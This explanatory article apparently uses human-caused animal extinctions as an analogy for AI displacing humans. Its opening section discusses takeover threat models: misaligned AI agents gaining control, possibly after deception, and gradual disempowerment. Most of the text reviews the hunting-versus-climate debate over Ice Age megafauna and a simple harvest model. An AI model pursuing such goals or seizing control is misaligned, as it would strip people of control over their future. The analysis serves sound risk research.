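# Displacement Without Hostility as a Pathway to Human Disempowerment by AI

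## What does displacement without hostility mean?

Displacement without hostility occurs when a population loses its place, numbers or influence to a more capable party that has no wish to harm it. Humans have displaced many animal species in this way. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think people could similarly lose their resources, influence or even lives to AI systems that bear them no ill will, and they often cite the animals as a precedent.

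The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco, where its caterpillars fed mostly on deerweed. As the city grew, construction destroyed the dunes until the butterfly survived at only a few sites. The entomologist W. Harry Lange collected the last specimens on 23 March 1941. *Whole genomes from the extinct Xerces Blue butterfly* (De-Dios, Fontsere et al., 2024) describes it as the first butterfly that human activity drove to global extinction. The people who built on the dunes wanted streets and houses, and as far as anyone knows, none of them wanted the butterfly gone.

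The builders may not have been the only cause of the Xerces blue's extinction. De-Dios and colleagues compared the genomes of four museum specimens with those of the Silvery Blue, the butterfly's closest relative, and found that the Xerces blue had 22% less genetic variation and more signs of background inbreeding. By their reconstruction, the population had been shrinking since the last glacial period, which began about 75,000 years ago, and the loss of the dunes was "likely the final blow". Imported Argentine ants may also have contributed. Grewe, Kronforst and colleagues (2021), whose DNA work in *Museum genomics reveals the Xerces blue butterfly* showed that it was a separate species from the Silvery Blue, mention a proposal that these ants crowded out the native ants that guarded its caterpillars. They add that Argentine ants elsewhere tend caterpillars of the same family, which weakens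 the idea. The long decline and the possible effect of the ants make it harder to say how much of the harm the builders did, but neither is evidence that the builders were hostile.

### Hostility and mechanism

On the dunes, people were the newcomer, the more capable party that had recently arrived, and the butterfly was the incumbent, the party already living there. When AI is the newcomer, people are the incumbent, and they also run the place where they live.

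In such an encounter, whether the newcomer is hostile is a separate question from how it harms the incumbents. A newcomer is hostile if it wants the incumbents harmed or gone. It can harm them by direct killing, which means harming their bodies, or by resource capture, which means taking the land, food, energy, income or roles on which they depend. Humans have killed animals and captured their resources, in each case both with and without hostility. A report that a newcomer killed the incumbents therefore doesn't establish that it hated them, though it is easily read as if it did.

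| | Direct killing | Resource capture |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | Deliberate extermination: bounties on wolves, campaigns against prairie dogs | Taking habitat in order to drive the incumbents out: draining marshes to get rid of malaria mosquitoes |
| **Not hostile** | Hunting for food: fur hunters killing Steller's sea cow for its meat | Habitat conversion: San Francisco's growth over the dunes of the Xerces blue |

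One way to tell the rows apart is to ask how the newcomer would react if the incumbents all vanished. The official who pays the wolf bounty would be pleased, while the sea-cow hunter would regret losing a source of food. The builder might not react at all, because he may never have heard of the butterfly.

Pest control is hostile in this sense because its purpose is to remove animals, even if whoever orders it feels no hatred and is thinking only about crops. The Utah prairie dog, a burrowing ground squirrel, went through a pest-control regime that *Genetic variation and population structure in a threatened species* describes as "particularly draconian". Its estimated population fell from about 95,000 in the 1920s to fewer than 3,300 in 1972, though plague, which reached North America in 1899, caused some of the decline.

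A single campaign can also fit two cells of the table. Prairie dogs as a group have lost 98% of their historical range, according to *Post‐translocation dynamics of black‐tailed prairie dogs (Cynomys ludovicianus)*. Black-footed ferrets, predators that cannot survive without prairie dogs, once numbered in the hundreds of thousands. *Evolving conservation* attributes their collapse to the eradication of prairie dogs and to the ferrets' susceptibility to disease. The people who eradicated the prairie dogs were hostile to them but not to the ferrets, so the campaign was hostile killing in the first case and resource capture in the second.

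The cause of a population's decline determines what would help it. Ecologists call the largest population that a habitat can support over time its carrying capacity. Hunting can remove animals faster than they breed without changing the carrying capacity, in which case the population may recover if the hunting stops in time. Resource capture lowers the carrying capacity itself, so a law against catching Xerces blue butterflies would not have helped them once the deerweed was gone. Hostility affects how persistent a newcomer is, because one that wants the incumbents gone has a motive to track down the last of them. A newcomer that wants only their land has no such motive, but it may still leave them nowhere to live if it wants all of the land.

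The distinction matters for interpreting the most famous evidence about newcomers and incumbents, the extinction of megafauna. Megafauna are large animals, usually over about 45 kilograms, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. Overkill is the hypothesis that human hunting caused most of the megafauna extinctions of the last 50,000 years. Researchers still dispute how much hunting and climate each contributed. But if overkill happened, it was killing without hostility, because people who lived on mammoths had every reason to want more of them. Even proof of overkill on every continent would not show that the hunters meant to wipe out the animals they killed. The extinctions are therefore a precedent for capable newcomers eliminating incumbents, but not for AI as an enemy.

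### The second species argument

The reasoning that carries such cases over to AI goes by the name of the second species argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, breaks it into three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss):

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it.
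2. Therefore, if another "species" arrives that outdoes humans in these abilities, control of the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what that future could have been worth will be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

The argument forecasts that AI systems that out-think humans will displace them, based on what happened to other animals when humans out-thought them. This inference is the argument's weakest step, and it doesn't account for what the AI systems would be trying to do. A more capable party that had no use for the existing inhabitants' land, or that wanted them to thrive, would not obviously displace anyone.

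*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) fills that gap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of the argument with four claims. First, people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. Second, those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. Third, those goals will be misaligned, meaning they will aim at outcomes people do not want and will trade off against human goals. Fourth, the development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future. Ngo thinks there is a significant chance that all four will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He is most confident of the first claim and least confident of the second, and sees room for reasonable disagreement about each. None of the four requires an AI to dislike anybody,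 because conflicting goals are enough, as they were on the dunes.

The argument's imagery is more persuasive than its logic, as some of its supporters concede. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who often uses the argument when he has room for only two sentences on AI risk, but calls it "very far from airtight". One objection is that humans may owe their dominance to shared culture and stored knowledge rather than individual intelligence.

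The best-known form of displacement without hostility is the gorilla problem, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond the one humans allow them. The gorilla problem is whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines substantially more intelligent than they are. Russell also wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it". Gorillas and chimpanzees still exist, but they have no say in whether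 they will continue to.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. By that definition, a newcomer can gain power over the incumbents without paying them any attention. Russell traces the danger to the fixed objectives people give machines. Nobody can specify human preferences completely, so these objectives leave out things people care about, and a highly competent machine pursues the objective it was given. Russell's account does not depend on machines becoming conscious and inventing their own purposes. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's more recent warning that AI systems could overpower their creators and leave human civilisation as "collateral damage", a military phrase for harm to people who were not the target.

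Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention, so asking whether AI will hate humanity gives researchers little guidance about which mechanisms to investigate. They find it more useful to ask what objective a system is pursuing, what actions are open to it and whether anyone could still intervene. They add that extra resources or continued operation might help a system achieve some further goal, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

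### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

Ngo's four claims describe a takeover by AI agents. In 2020, Ngo gave little credence to slower, structural routes to harm, including a scenario that the AI researcher Paul Christiano called "going out with a whimper", because hardly anyone had investigated how they might lead to lasting damage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) supplied a detailed account. In a sudden takeover, misaligned AI systems act abruptly to secure a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. In gradual disempowerment, firms, governments and individuals hand over one function after another because AI is the more competitive choice, without any abrupt move or coordinated seizure of power. Human influence over the economy, culture and states shrinks as these come to depend less on human participation. In the terms of the table, this is resource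 capture without hostility, with income and roles in place of sand dunes. A takeover need not be hostile either, since a system might seize control only because control helps it with something else. The two differ in speed and coordination, but gradual disempowerment is not slower because the AI systems have good character.

### Extinction, decline and loss of control

Extinction is the death of every member of a species, as happened to the Xerces blue butterfly. Population decline is a fall in numbers that leaves survivors, as happened to the Utah prairie dog. Loss of control may leave the incumbents alive, and even comfortable, while somebody else decides their future.

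The black-footed ferret comes closer to the third condition. *Reproductive endocrinology of endangered black-footed ferrets* recounts how disease cut the last known population to 18 animals, which conservationists took into captivity. Seven of them founded a breeding programme that continues today, with about 300 ferrets in six facilities. Its managers choose mating pairs to limit inbreeding and release some of the young each year. *Evolving conservation* puts the total now alive, including those at reintroduction sites, at roughly 650. The species has survived, but under conditions that people set. A species can even grow in number while losing control, as domestic chickens have. They outnumber people several times over but decide almost nothing about their lives.

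For humans, the corresponding outcomes also need separate arguments. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and do not treat them as interchangeable. To argue that humans would go extinct, one has to explain why people scattered across the planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. A financial collapse or a regional war would not be enough. Permanent disempowerment requires no disaster and is compatible with material prosperity, but to argue that it would happen, one has to show that people would lose every realistic means of regaining influence. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself establish that.

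Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of economic influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also think the process could plausibly end in extinction, but that claim needs its own support. A dead butterfly is poor evidence that people would lose their votes or bargaining power. Nor does a ferret in a breeding centre give much reason to think they would die out. The Ice Age record consists largely of extinctions, because bones can show roughly when a species disappeared but very little about how its members fared beforehand. It therefore bears most directly on extinction, which comes last, if at all, in accounts of gradual disempowerment.

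## Did hunting or climate change kill the large Ice Age animals?

Fifty thousand years ago, every continent except Antarctica had elephants or their relatives, giant ground sloths or giant marsupials. Most of these animals have since died out, and researchers have argued for more than 200 years about whether people or a changing climate killed them. Worldwide, the evidence favours a large human role, but it is more divided for North America and Eurasia. There is much less evidence on how people contributed to the extinctions.

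### The scale of the losses

The largest species were the most likely to die out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning et al., 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammal averaging a tonne or more, of which only 11 were still alive in the year 1000. (The late Quaternary covers roughly the last 130,000 years.) Many horses, camels, giant armadillos and other herbivores above 50 kilograms also died out, as did large predators such as the sabre-toothed cats. Very few mammal species between 1 and 9 kilograms died out, and hardly any plant or insect species did.

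*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) counts 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms that disappeared from the whole world or from a continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. With the more usual cut-off of 44 kilograms, the count is 154. The table gives the paper's figures by continent, alongside the periods of loss from Svenning and colleagues. The continental figures add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from more than one continent.

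| Continent | Large mammal species lost | When they disappeared | Were earlier human species there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Over a long period | Yes, they evolved there |
| Asia | 38 | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region | Yes, in most regions |
| Europe | 19 | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region | Yes |
| Australasia | 26 | Mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | No |
| North America | 43 | From 20,000–15,000 until as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | No |
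| South America | 62 | From 20,000–15,000 until as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | No |

Some continents had more species to lose, so proportions are more informative than counts. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammal species, whereas Uruguay lost 78%. According to Svenning and colleagues, Australia lost every land animal above 50 kilograms.

### Martin's overkill hypothesis

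Scholars had thought of most of today's explanations by the 1830s. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review, traces the overhunting explanation to 1799 and the gradual climate change explanation to 1832, with the biblical flood as an early rival. The debate had stalled by the end of the 19th century because nobody could date the bones well enough to settle it. Radiocarbon dating, which uses the decay of radioactive carbon in once-living material, solved that problem in the 1950s.

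In the mid-1960s Paul Martin, an American palaeoecologist, used the new dates to propose the overkill hypothesis. He argued that people with specialised hunting weapons entered North America near the end of the last ice age, met animals that had no experience of human hunters, and killed them faster than they could breed. He thought these hunters were the Clovis people, whose distinctive stone spear points date from around 13,000 years ago. Martin later extended the hypothesis to other continents and islands.

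The overkill hypothesis now comes in several versions. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) distinguishes a slow overkill that took thousands of years from the "blitzkrieg" version, in which the animals died out within centuries of people's arrival. A third version, "sitzkrieg", adds fires, broken-up habitat and disease to the hunting. Even Svenning and colleagues, who think people were the main cause of the extinctions, reject the blitzkrieg version because many species lived alongside people for millennia. In South America alone, the known kill sites span about 10,000 years.

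### The case for humans

The extinctions happened at different times in different places, broadly in the order in which modern humans arrived. Australia's came first and those of the Americas much later. Large animals survived in the Antilles until about 4,000 years ago, on Madagascar until about 1,000 years ago and in New Zealand until about 600 years ago. A single worldwide change in climate can't account for dates so far apart. A series of regional changes might, but that explanation would also have to account for why the same animals had survived so many earlier changes.

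Svenning and colleagues put a lot of weight on the large animals' survival through earlier ice ages. The Earth has gone through repeated ice ages over the past million years, each lasting roughly 100,000 years. Several before the last one brought larger ice sheets to the northern hemisphere, or more severe cooling and greater changes in vegetation. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared from both around 10,000 years ago. Most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical climates, unlike cold specialists such as the woolly mammoth, and many could eat a wide range of plants. Horses have also done well since people brought them back to North America, which suggests that the continent had not become unfit for them.

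Climate change also doesn't easily explain why the extinctions fell mostly on large animals. When earlier climate changes caused extinctions, they hit European trees and Atlantic molluscs, among others, but large mammals stayed diverse. Hunters are most dangerous to big animals because they breed slowly. Stanford University's *When did humans start influencing biodiversity?* describes a study led by the palaeoecologist Felisa Smith, who compiled the body sizes, ranges and fates of mammals over the last 125,000 years. Smith's team found the bias towards large animals on every continent, and it grew stronger over time. In Africa it began before modern humans had left the continent, so it may reflect the spread of human hunting more than the arrival of one species of human.

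To compare the two influences, Sandom and colleagues divided the world's mainland into 229 areas, mostly countries or states, and calculated the proportion of large mammals each had lost. They then tested how well the severity of climate change and the area's human history predicted that proportion. They measured the severity of climate change mainly by the difference in temperature and rainfall between the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and today. They sorted human history into three categories: places where humans first evolved, places that earlier human species had reached, and places where modern humans were the first to arrive.

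Human history accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between areas. The best combination of climate measures accounted for 20%, and adding it to human history improved the prediction only slightly. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar climate changes, but South America had some of the heaviest losses in the world and sub-Saharan Africa the lightest. California lost 21 species, 53% of its total, though its climate changed relatively little. The mastodon, an extinct relative of the elephants, fed on the twigs of bald cypress in Florida, where the tree still grows.

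The 64% figure needs some care because the three categories of human history largely follow continental borders, so any other difference between Africa, Eurasia and the rest of the world would also show up as an effect of human history. Sandom and colleagues also compared places rather than dates. Their analysis can show that losses were worst where modern humans were the first humans to arrive, but not that each species declined after people reached it. Later global studies have mostly agreed with them, though. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) attributes an "overriding impact" to our species.

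### The case against overkill

If people hunted dozens of kinds of animal to extinction, archaeologists should find the remains of some of the hunts. Grayson and Meltzer (2002) looked for these remains in North America. According to the University of Washington's *Evidence acquits Clovis people of ancient killings, archaeologists say* (2003), they searched a database of where the continent's mammals had lived over the past 40,000 years. They found 76 Clovis-age sites that might preserve signs of hunting, 75 in the United States and one in Canada. Only 14 gave strong evidence that people had hunted a now-extinct mammal: mammoths at 12 sites and mastodons at the other two.

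At least 37 genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared from North America, about 80% of its large animals. By this count, 35 have no secure Clovis kill site. Grayson and Meltzer accepted that Clovis people sometimes killed mammoths, but concluded that the archaeological record does not support the idea that people played a significant part in the extinctions there.

Defenders of overkill reply that we should expect about this many sites. They argue that most bones rot, there were few hunters, and quick extinctions would have left little time for kill sites to build up. Species that survived, and that people certainly hunted, have left few butchery sites too. Meltzer revisited the question in 2015 and found "less to these claims than meets the eye". Grayson objects that a hypothesis that predicts a lack of evidence for itself can't be tested by looking for evidence. The 2025 review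 notes that after decades of argument, archaeologists still haven't agreed on how many kill sites overkill would need. The scarcity of sites is a reason to doubt that hunting was intensive, but it has little bearing on whether people harmed the animals in ways that leave no spear points among the bones.

Stewart and colleagues tested overkill differently, by checking whether the numbers of large animals in North America fell as the number of people rose. They could not directly count populations from 13,000 years ago, so they used radiocarbon dates as a substitute. More dated bones from a given century suggest more animals, and more dated hearths suggest more people. They had dates for 521 individual animals and 938 dates from human sites. To estimate temperature, they used an ice core from northern Greenland, where the ratio of two forms of oxygen in each layer records how warm the air was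 when the snow fell.

The difficulty with this approach is that radiocarbon dates are uncertain, often by a century or more. Earlier researchers had added up the probabilities for all the dates into a single curve, which confuses a change in the number of animals with uncertainty about when they lived. Stewart and colleagues instead generated many possible histories, each of which assigned every bone a date within its margin of error. For each history, they fitted a model that explains the number of dated animals by a weighted sum:

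β₀ + β₁ × (dated human sites) + β₂ × (ice-core temperature) + β₃ × (expected loss of older remains)

They then pooled the results. β₁ should be negative if a growing population of hunters caused the decline, and β₂ should be positive if cooling did. For the period from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, β₁ was indistinguishable from zero and β₂ was positive, at around 0.1 in most versions of the model. The results were the same for all the animals together and for separate species and regions. An analysis of the longer period from 20,000 to 10,000 years ago showed the same link with temperature.

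According to Stewart and colleagues, the decline came mostly with the Younger Dryas, a sudden return to near-glacial cold that began about 12,900 years ago. Large animals had survived colder periods, but the researchers think the combination of conditions in this one was unusually harsh. Extreme differences between summer and winter shortened the growing season, and rising carbon dioxide may have made plants less nutritious. Around the Great Lakes, pine forest replaced the spruce that mastodons depended on, in some places within a century. Mammoths and sloths also declined in the American Southwest, but plant records there disagree so much that the researchers could not say why.

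The finding does not rule out hunting as a cause. β₁ measures the effect of a growing human population, but a small, steady number of hunters could have done great harm without leaving more hearths behind. In *Did climate change drive the extinction of North America’s megafauna?*, their account of the study for general readers, Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that people may still have cut herds off from one another or finished off populations that were already failing. The number of dated bones also depends on which bones researchers chose to date. Broughton and Weitzel, who assembled the dates, used them in 2018 to argue for a mixture of causes, so the answer depends partly on the statistical method.

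A second kind of evidence gives a different date for the decline. The fungus *Sporormiella* grows on the dung of large herbivores, and its spores settle in lake mud, so fewer spores in a layer suggest fewer animals. In eastern North America, the spores become scarcer between about 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, during a relatively mild period before the cold of the Younger Dryas. Svenning and colleagues take this to mean that the cold can't have started the decline. But Stewart and colleagues infer from bones that the animals were increasing at that time. Both records are indirect, and until someone explains why they differ, the timing of the decline in North America remains unsettled.

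### Why the answer differs between regions

The cause is hard to determine in North America because people spread across the continent while its climate was changing sharply. Of the 37 genera lost there, 16 have last known dates between 13,800 and 11,400 years ago, a period that includes the Clovis people, a warm spell and the start of the Younger Dryas. Last known dates are also a poor guide to when animals died out. The last sabre-toothed cat almost certainly isn't among the fossils found so far, and DNA in soil shows that mammoths survived long after the date of their youngest known bones. With errors that large, researchers can't easily tell which of several events in the same few centuries came first.

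In Australia the cause is hard to determine mainly because the dates are uncertain. Most of the extinctions happened near or beyond the limit of radiocarbon dating, about 50,000 years ago, and around a third of the extinct species have no dates. Estimates of when people arrived range from 72,000 to 44,000 years ago. Researchers who place the extinctions between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago think they followed the spread of people. Others argue that the continent had been drying for hundreds of thousands of years, that some species died out before people arrived, and that other species lived alongside people for a very long time.

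The better-dated local records favour a human cause. In north-eastern Australia, spores of dung fungi became scarcer about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable. This was after people arrived but before the vegetation changed, so the plants seem to have responded to the loss of the animals. Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, also concluded that climate was not the cause. But nobody has found a kill site in Australia or New Guinea, so although the case that people caused the extinctions there is reasonably good, there is no direct evidence that they did it by hunting.

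The evidence for climate change as the cause is strongest in Eurasia. Sandom and colleagues found a link between temperature change and losses only there, and the losses were heavier in the north-west, where temperatures had changed most. Grayson also argued against overkill, Archaeology Magazine reported, noting that northern Siberia and south-western France lost large animals at about the same time as North America, after radical changes in climate but without a sudden influx of hunters. Sandom and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that the cold north had been a refuge from earlier human species until modern humans learned to live there. Woolly mammoths did retreat northwards, and the last of them survived beyond the range of people. The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict much the same geographic pattern of losses.

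Islands give the clearest evidence of a human role. People reached many of them within the last few thousand years, when the climate was fairly stable, and the large animals disappeared soon afterwards. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, had steady numbers until people came. Madagascar is a more complicated case. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) attributes the first declines to drought in the driest part of the island and to the arrival of farmers and herders in the wetter parts. The spread of farming and herding then wiped out the large native animals across the island.

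An influential 2004 review by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues had already reached different conclusions for different continents. According to Sandom and colleagues' summary, the review named humans as the main cause in Australia and North America and climate as the main cause in Europe, and found too little data to judge Africa, Asia or South America. Part of the variation between continents is real, since animals in Africa and southern Asia had evolved alongside human hunters and those in the Americas had not. The rest comes from differences in the quality of the evidence. Researchers can easily establish the order of events on an island that people reached 600 years ago, but not on a continent that people reached at an uncertain date during a climatic upheaval.

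### Models that combine the two

Many researchers think hunting and climate change together caused the extinctions. In one version, a changing climate shrank the animals' ranges and people killed the survivors. In another, hunting had already thinned the herds, so they could no longer recover from a run of bad years as they had in earlier ice ages. A combination would explain why the animals withstood earlier changes in climate and why so many losses came at times of climatic stress.

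Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) simulated such a combination in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*. Their global computer model represents about 2,000 species of land mammal, including humans, over time. The climate determines which places suit each species, and the species compete with and eat one another. In an earlier account of the model, Venugopal and colleagues reported that it reproduces the observed distribution of mammal species and their total mass well, which is some reason to trust it about the past.

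In the simulation, the coldest part of the last ice age changed habitats dramatically and left large animals more vulnerable. The spread of "culturally advanced modern humans" then played a crucial part in driving mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths to extinction. The conference abstract doesn't give figures for how much climate and humans each contributed, or separate the animals that people killed from those they outcompeted. A model like this can show that climate and humans together could have caused the extinctions, but its conclusion depends on how deadly its programmers made the simulated humans.

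Sandom and colleagues argued against the view that hunting and climatic stress made each other worse. If that view were right, the effect of climate should have been strongest where animals faced modern humans for the first time, but they found no effect of climate in those places. However, their measure of climate was coarse, since it compared the coldest point of the ice age with the present and left out short shocks such as the Younger Dryas. Climate may have determined when a weakened population died out, but not how many species each country lost.

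### What a count of papers can show

The 2025 review mapped how researchers divide over the cause of the extinctions. Its lead author, Mathew Stewart, also led the 2021 study that favoured climate. The reviewers searched two databases for articles on the extinctions and, after screening, recorded the main cause, if any, proposed in each of 360 papers published from 1959 to 2024. The proposed cause was humans in 82 papers (23%), climate in another 82 (23%) and a mixture in 71 (20%). About a third gave no main cause.

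The overall split was even, but disciplines differed widely. In ecology journals, 36% of papers named humans as the main cause and 17% named climate. In Quaternary science, the study of the geology and environments of the recent ice ages, 31% named climate and 15% named humans. Most archaeology papers (58%) named no main cause. The balance also varied by region. Papers on Australia and the Americas were divided fairly evenly, those on Eurasia and the Arctic mostly favoured climate, and almost all those on islands favoured humans, as did the great majority of global studies.

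Opinion has also shifted. Among papers that took a position, the share attributing the extinctions to climate peaked at 44% in the early 2010s and has since fallen to 28%. The share attributing them to humans has stayed at about 38% since 2010, while the share attributing them to a mixture of the two has risen from 19% to 35%. Much of the change came as ecologists entered the field with large statistical comparisons, nearly all of which point to humans as the cause. Archaeologists and Quaternary scientists object that these comparisons rely on poorly dated fossils and have included errors in the data.

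These percentages are not the probabilities that the hypotheses are true, because they give a paper on one species in one valley the same weight as a study of every continent, and a weak analysis the same weight as a careful one. The papers are also not independent. Many use the same collections of dates, as the rival studies of North America did, and the reviewers found that a fairly small number of groups of co-authors had shaped much of the debate. The percentages also depend on which places researchers chose to study. Work on North America concentrates on the north, where climate swings were largest, and few studies cover mainland Africa.

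The equal counts for humans and climate may not reflect a disagreement. A paper that attributes the decline of one Arctic species to climate and a paper that attributes losses on Madagascar to people can both be right. The count is good evidence that specialists haven't reached a consensus about the continents, and that a researcher's training predicts the answer better than it should. Judging between the hypotheses requires examining the dates, bones and spores.

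### Cause and mechanism

The question of whether people or the climate caused the extinctions is separate from whether the animals were killed directly or lost what they lived on. In nearly all climate explanations, the animals died out because they lost their habitat. Forest replaced grassland or grassland replaced forest, droughts lasted longer, growing seasons shortened, and the land could feed fewer animals. In Stewart and colleagues' account of the Great Lakes, mastodons would have died out even without hunting, because the spruce woodland they depended on had disappeared.

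Some explanations that blame humans involve killing, whether by hunting adults, selectively hunting the young, or taking eggs from giant birds. Others involve fire, clearing and breaking up habitat, and competition from livestock. According to the 2025 review, researchers have recently paid more attention to these indirect pressures. Madagascar's farmers and herders did much of their damage by changing how the land was used. A finding that people caused an extinction, such as Sandom and colleagues' 64%, therefore doesn't show that they hunted the animals to death.

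The best argument that hunting was the main mechanism is that large species suffered much more than small ones. Svenning and colleagues, following a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Barnosky, hold that changes to habitat, introduced predators and disease cannot explain this difference or why it was so general. Stewart and colleagues weaken the argument somewhat by pointing out that big animals are also especially vulnerable when habitat breaks up, because they need large ranges, live at low densities and breed slowly. But if broken-up habitat had been the main cause on every continent, more small animals and plants should have died out too, so hunting still fits the worldwide pattern better.

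Hunting may also have harmed some predators indirectly, just as eradicating prairie dogs harmed black-footed ferrets. People who killed large herbivores took food from the predators that depended on them. Unlike sabre-toothed cats, people could eat plants and small game when large animals ran short. Stewart and colleagues see a dip in sabre-toothed cat numbers around the time Clovis points appear, though they have few dated specimens. But Svenning and colleagues cite tooth-wear studies that show no sign of large carnivores going hungry before they died out.

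## How can hunting for food wipe out a species?

Predators rarely exterminate their prey. When the prey become scarce, the predators go hungry and raise fewer young, and the prey recover. Some critics of the overkill hypothesis have therefore argued that people who lived on mammoths should have starved before they killed the last one. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt adds that prey evolve better defences as their predators improve. Steinhardt concludes that a predator usually causes an extinction only when it enters a place whose animals have not adapted to it and eats several species, so that it can survive on the others while it wipes one out.

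### Why hunters did not starve

Bulte, Horan and Shogren (2006) point out in *Megafauna extinction* that people could have hunted megafauna to extinction and survived only if they had something else to eat. In 1975, an economist named Smith suggested that early farming supplied that food. Bulte and colleagues tested the idea with a model in which households divide their time between hunting, growing plants and making other goods. The human population grows when households have more than enough to eat and shrinks when they have too little.

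In the model, farming tended to protect the large animals. As the herds thinned, a day's hunting brought in less meat, and eventually a household did better by tending its plants. Small game had the opposite effect because deer and other fast-breeding animals kept people fed and still hunting, so they came across the remaining large animals by chance. When the model included small game, the large animals died out under a wide range of assumptions.

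Hunters also get more meat for their effort from prey that have not learned to fear them. This naivety could explain why losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had lived alongside human hunters from the start. But behaviour doesn't fossilise, and *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* says that nobody knows what form the animals' adaptation took. Animals that people hunt today tend to become smaller and reproduce more, which is different from becoming wary. Africa and Eurasia may also have lost their slowest and most easily hunted species long before, in which case the survivors had not learned to avoid hunters but had always been hard to catch.

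### A model of a hunted population

Large animals also breed slowly, and a standard equation for a harvested population shows how much this matters:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

N is the number of animals, t is time in years, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. K is the carrying capacity. The growth rate r is how fast a small population would increase each year with plenty of food and no hunters, so r = 0.05 means 5% a year. The term (1 − N/K) slows this growth as the habitat fills up. The hunting rate h is the fraction of the animals that hunters kill each year. Keeping h constant assumes that hunters have other food, so they neither starve nor give up as the animals become scarce.

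The population stops changing when births balance deaths. Setting dN/dt to zero and dividing by N gives r(1 − N/K) = h, which rearranges to:

N = K(1 − h/r)

Light hunting therefore leaves a smaller but stable population. As h approaches r, the stable population shrinks towards zero. Once h reaches r, the species dies out, because hunters kill animals at least as fast as the animals could breed even without crowding.

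A slow-breeding species might grow by at most 5% a year (r = 0.05) in a habitat that can support 10,000 animals (K = 10,000). If hunters kill 3% of the animals a year, the population settles at 4,000. If they kill 6%, it falls to a single animal after roughly 740 years.

| Years of hunting | Animals left at h = 0.03 | Animals left at h = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 5,100 | 2,000 |
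| 100 | 4,400 | 880 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 11 |
| 740 | 4,000 | 1 |

A species that breeds ten times as fast would survive the same hunting. With r = 0.5, its population would settle at 8,800 if 6% were hunted each year. The hunters can therefore keep feeding themselves on this species while they hunt the slower-breeding one to extinction.

Extinction takes 740 years in this example, but four-fifths of the animals disappear in the first 50, fast enough that people might notice. The decline then slows to between 1% and 2% a year, which hunters could easily mistake for bad luck. The early decline would also be hard to notice if hunting built up gradually, as it would when a small band of settlers multiplied. If h rose from zero by 0.0001 a year, the species would lose at most a tenth of its original numbers in any 50-year period, but it would still be heading for extinction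 once h passed r.

Overhunting hurts the hunters too. Those who kill 3% of the herd a year can take 120 animals every year indefinitely. Those who kill 6% take 600 in the first year, but within about 50 years their catch drops to 120, for twice the effort, and it keeps falling. They would do better to kill fewer animals, but when nobody owns the herd, another band may take the animals they spare. Bulte and colleagues also assume that foragers planned their food supply no more than a year ahead, which they say fits what archaeologists know of hunter-gatherers.

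### Alroy's simulation of North America

In 2001 the palaeontologist John Alroy used a much more detailed model of this kind to test whether hunting alone could have caused the North American extinctions. His simulation started with 100 people 14,000 years ago and followed 41 species of large plant-eating mammal, 30 of which are now extinct. In his preferred run the human population grew by up to 1.66% a year and reached about a million within 700 years. The herds held steady for about 500 years and then collapsed.

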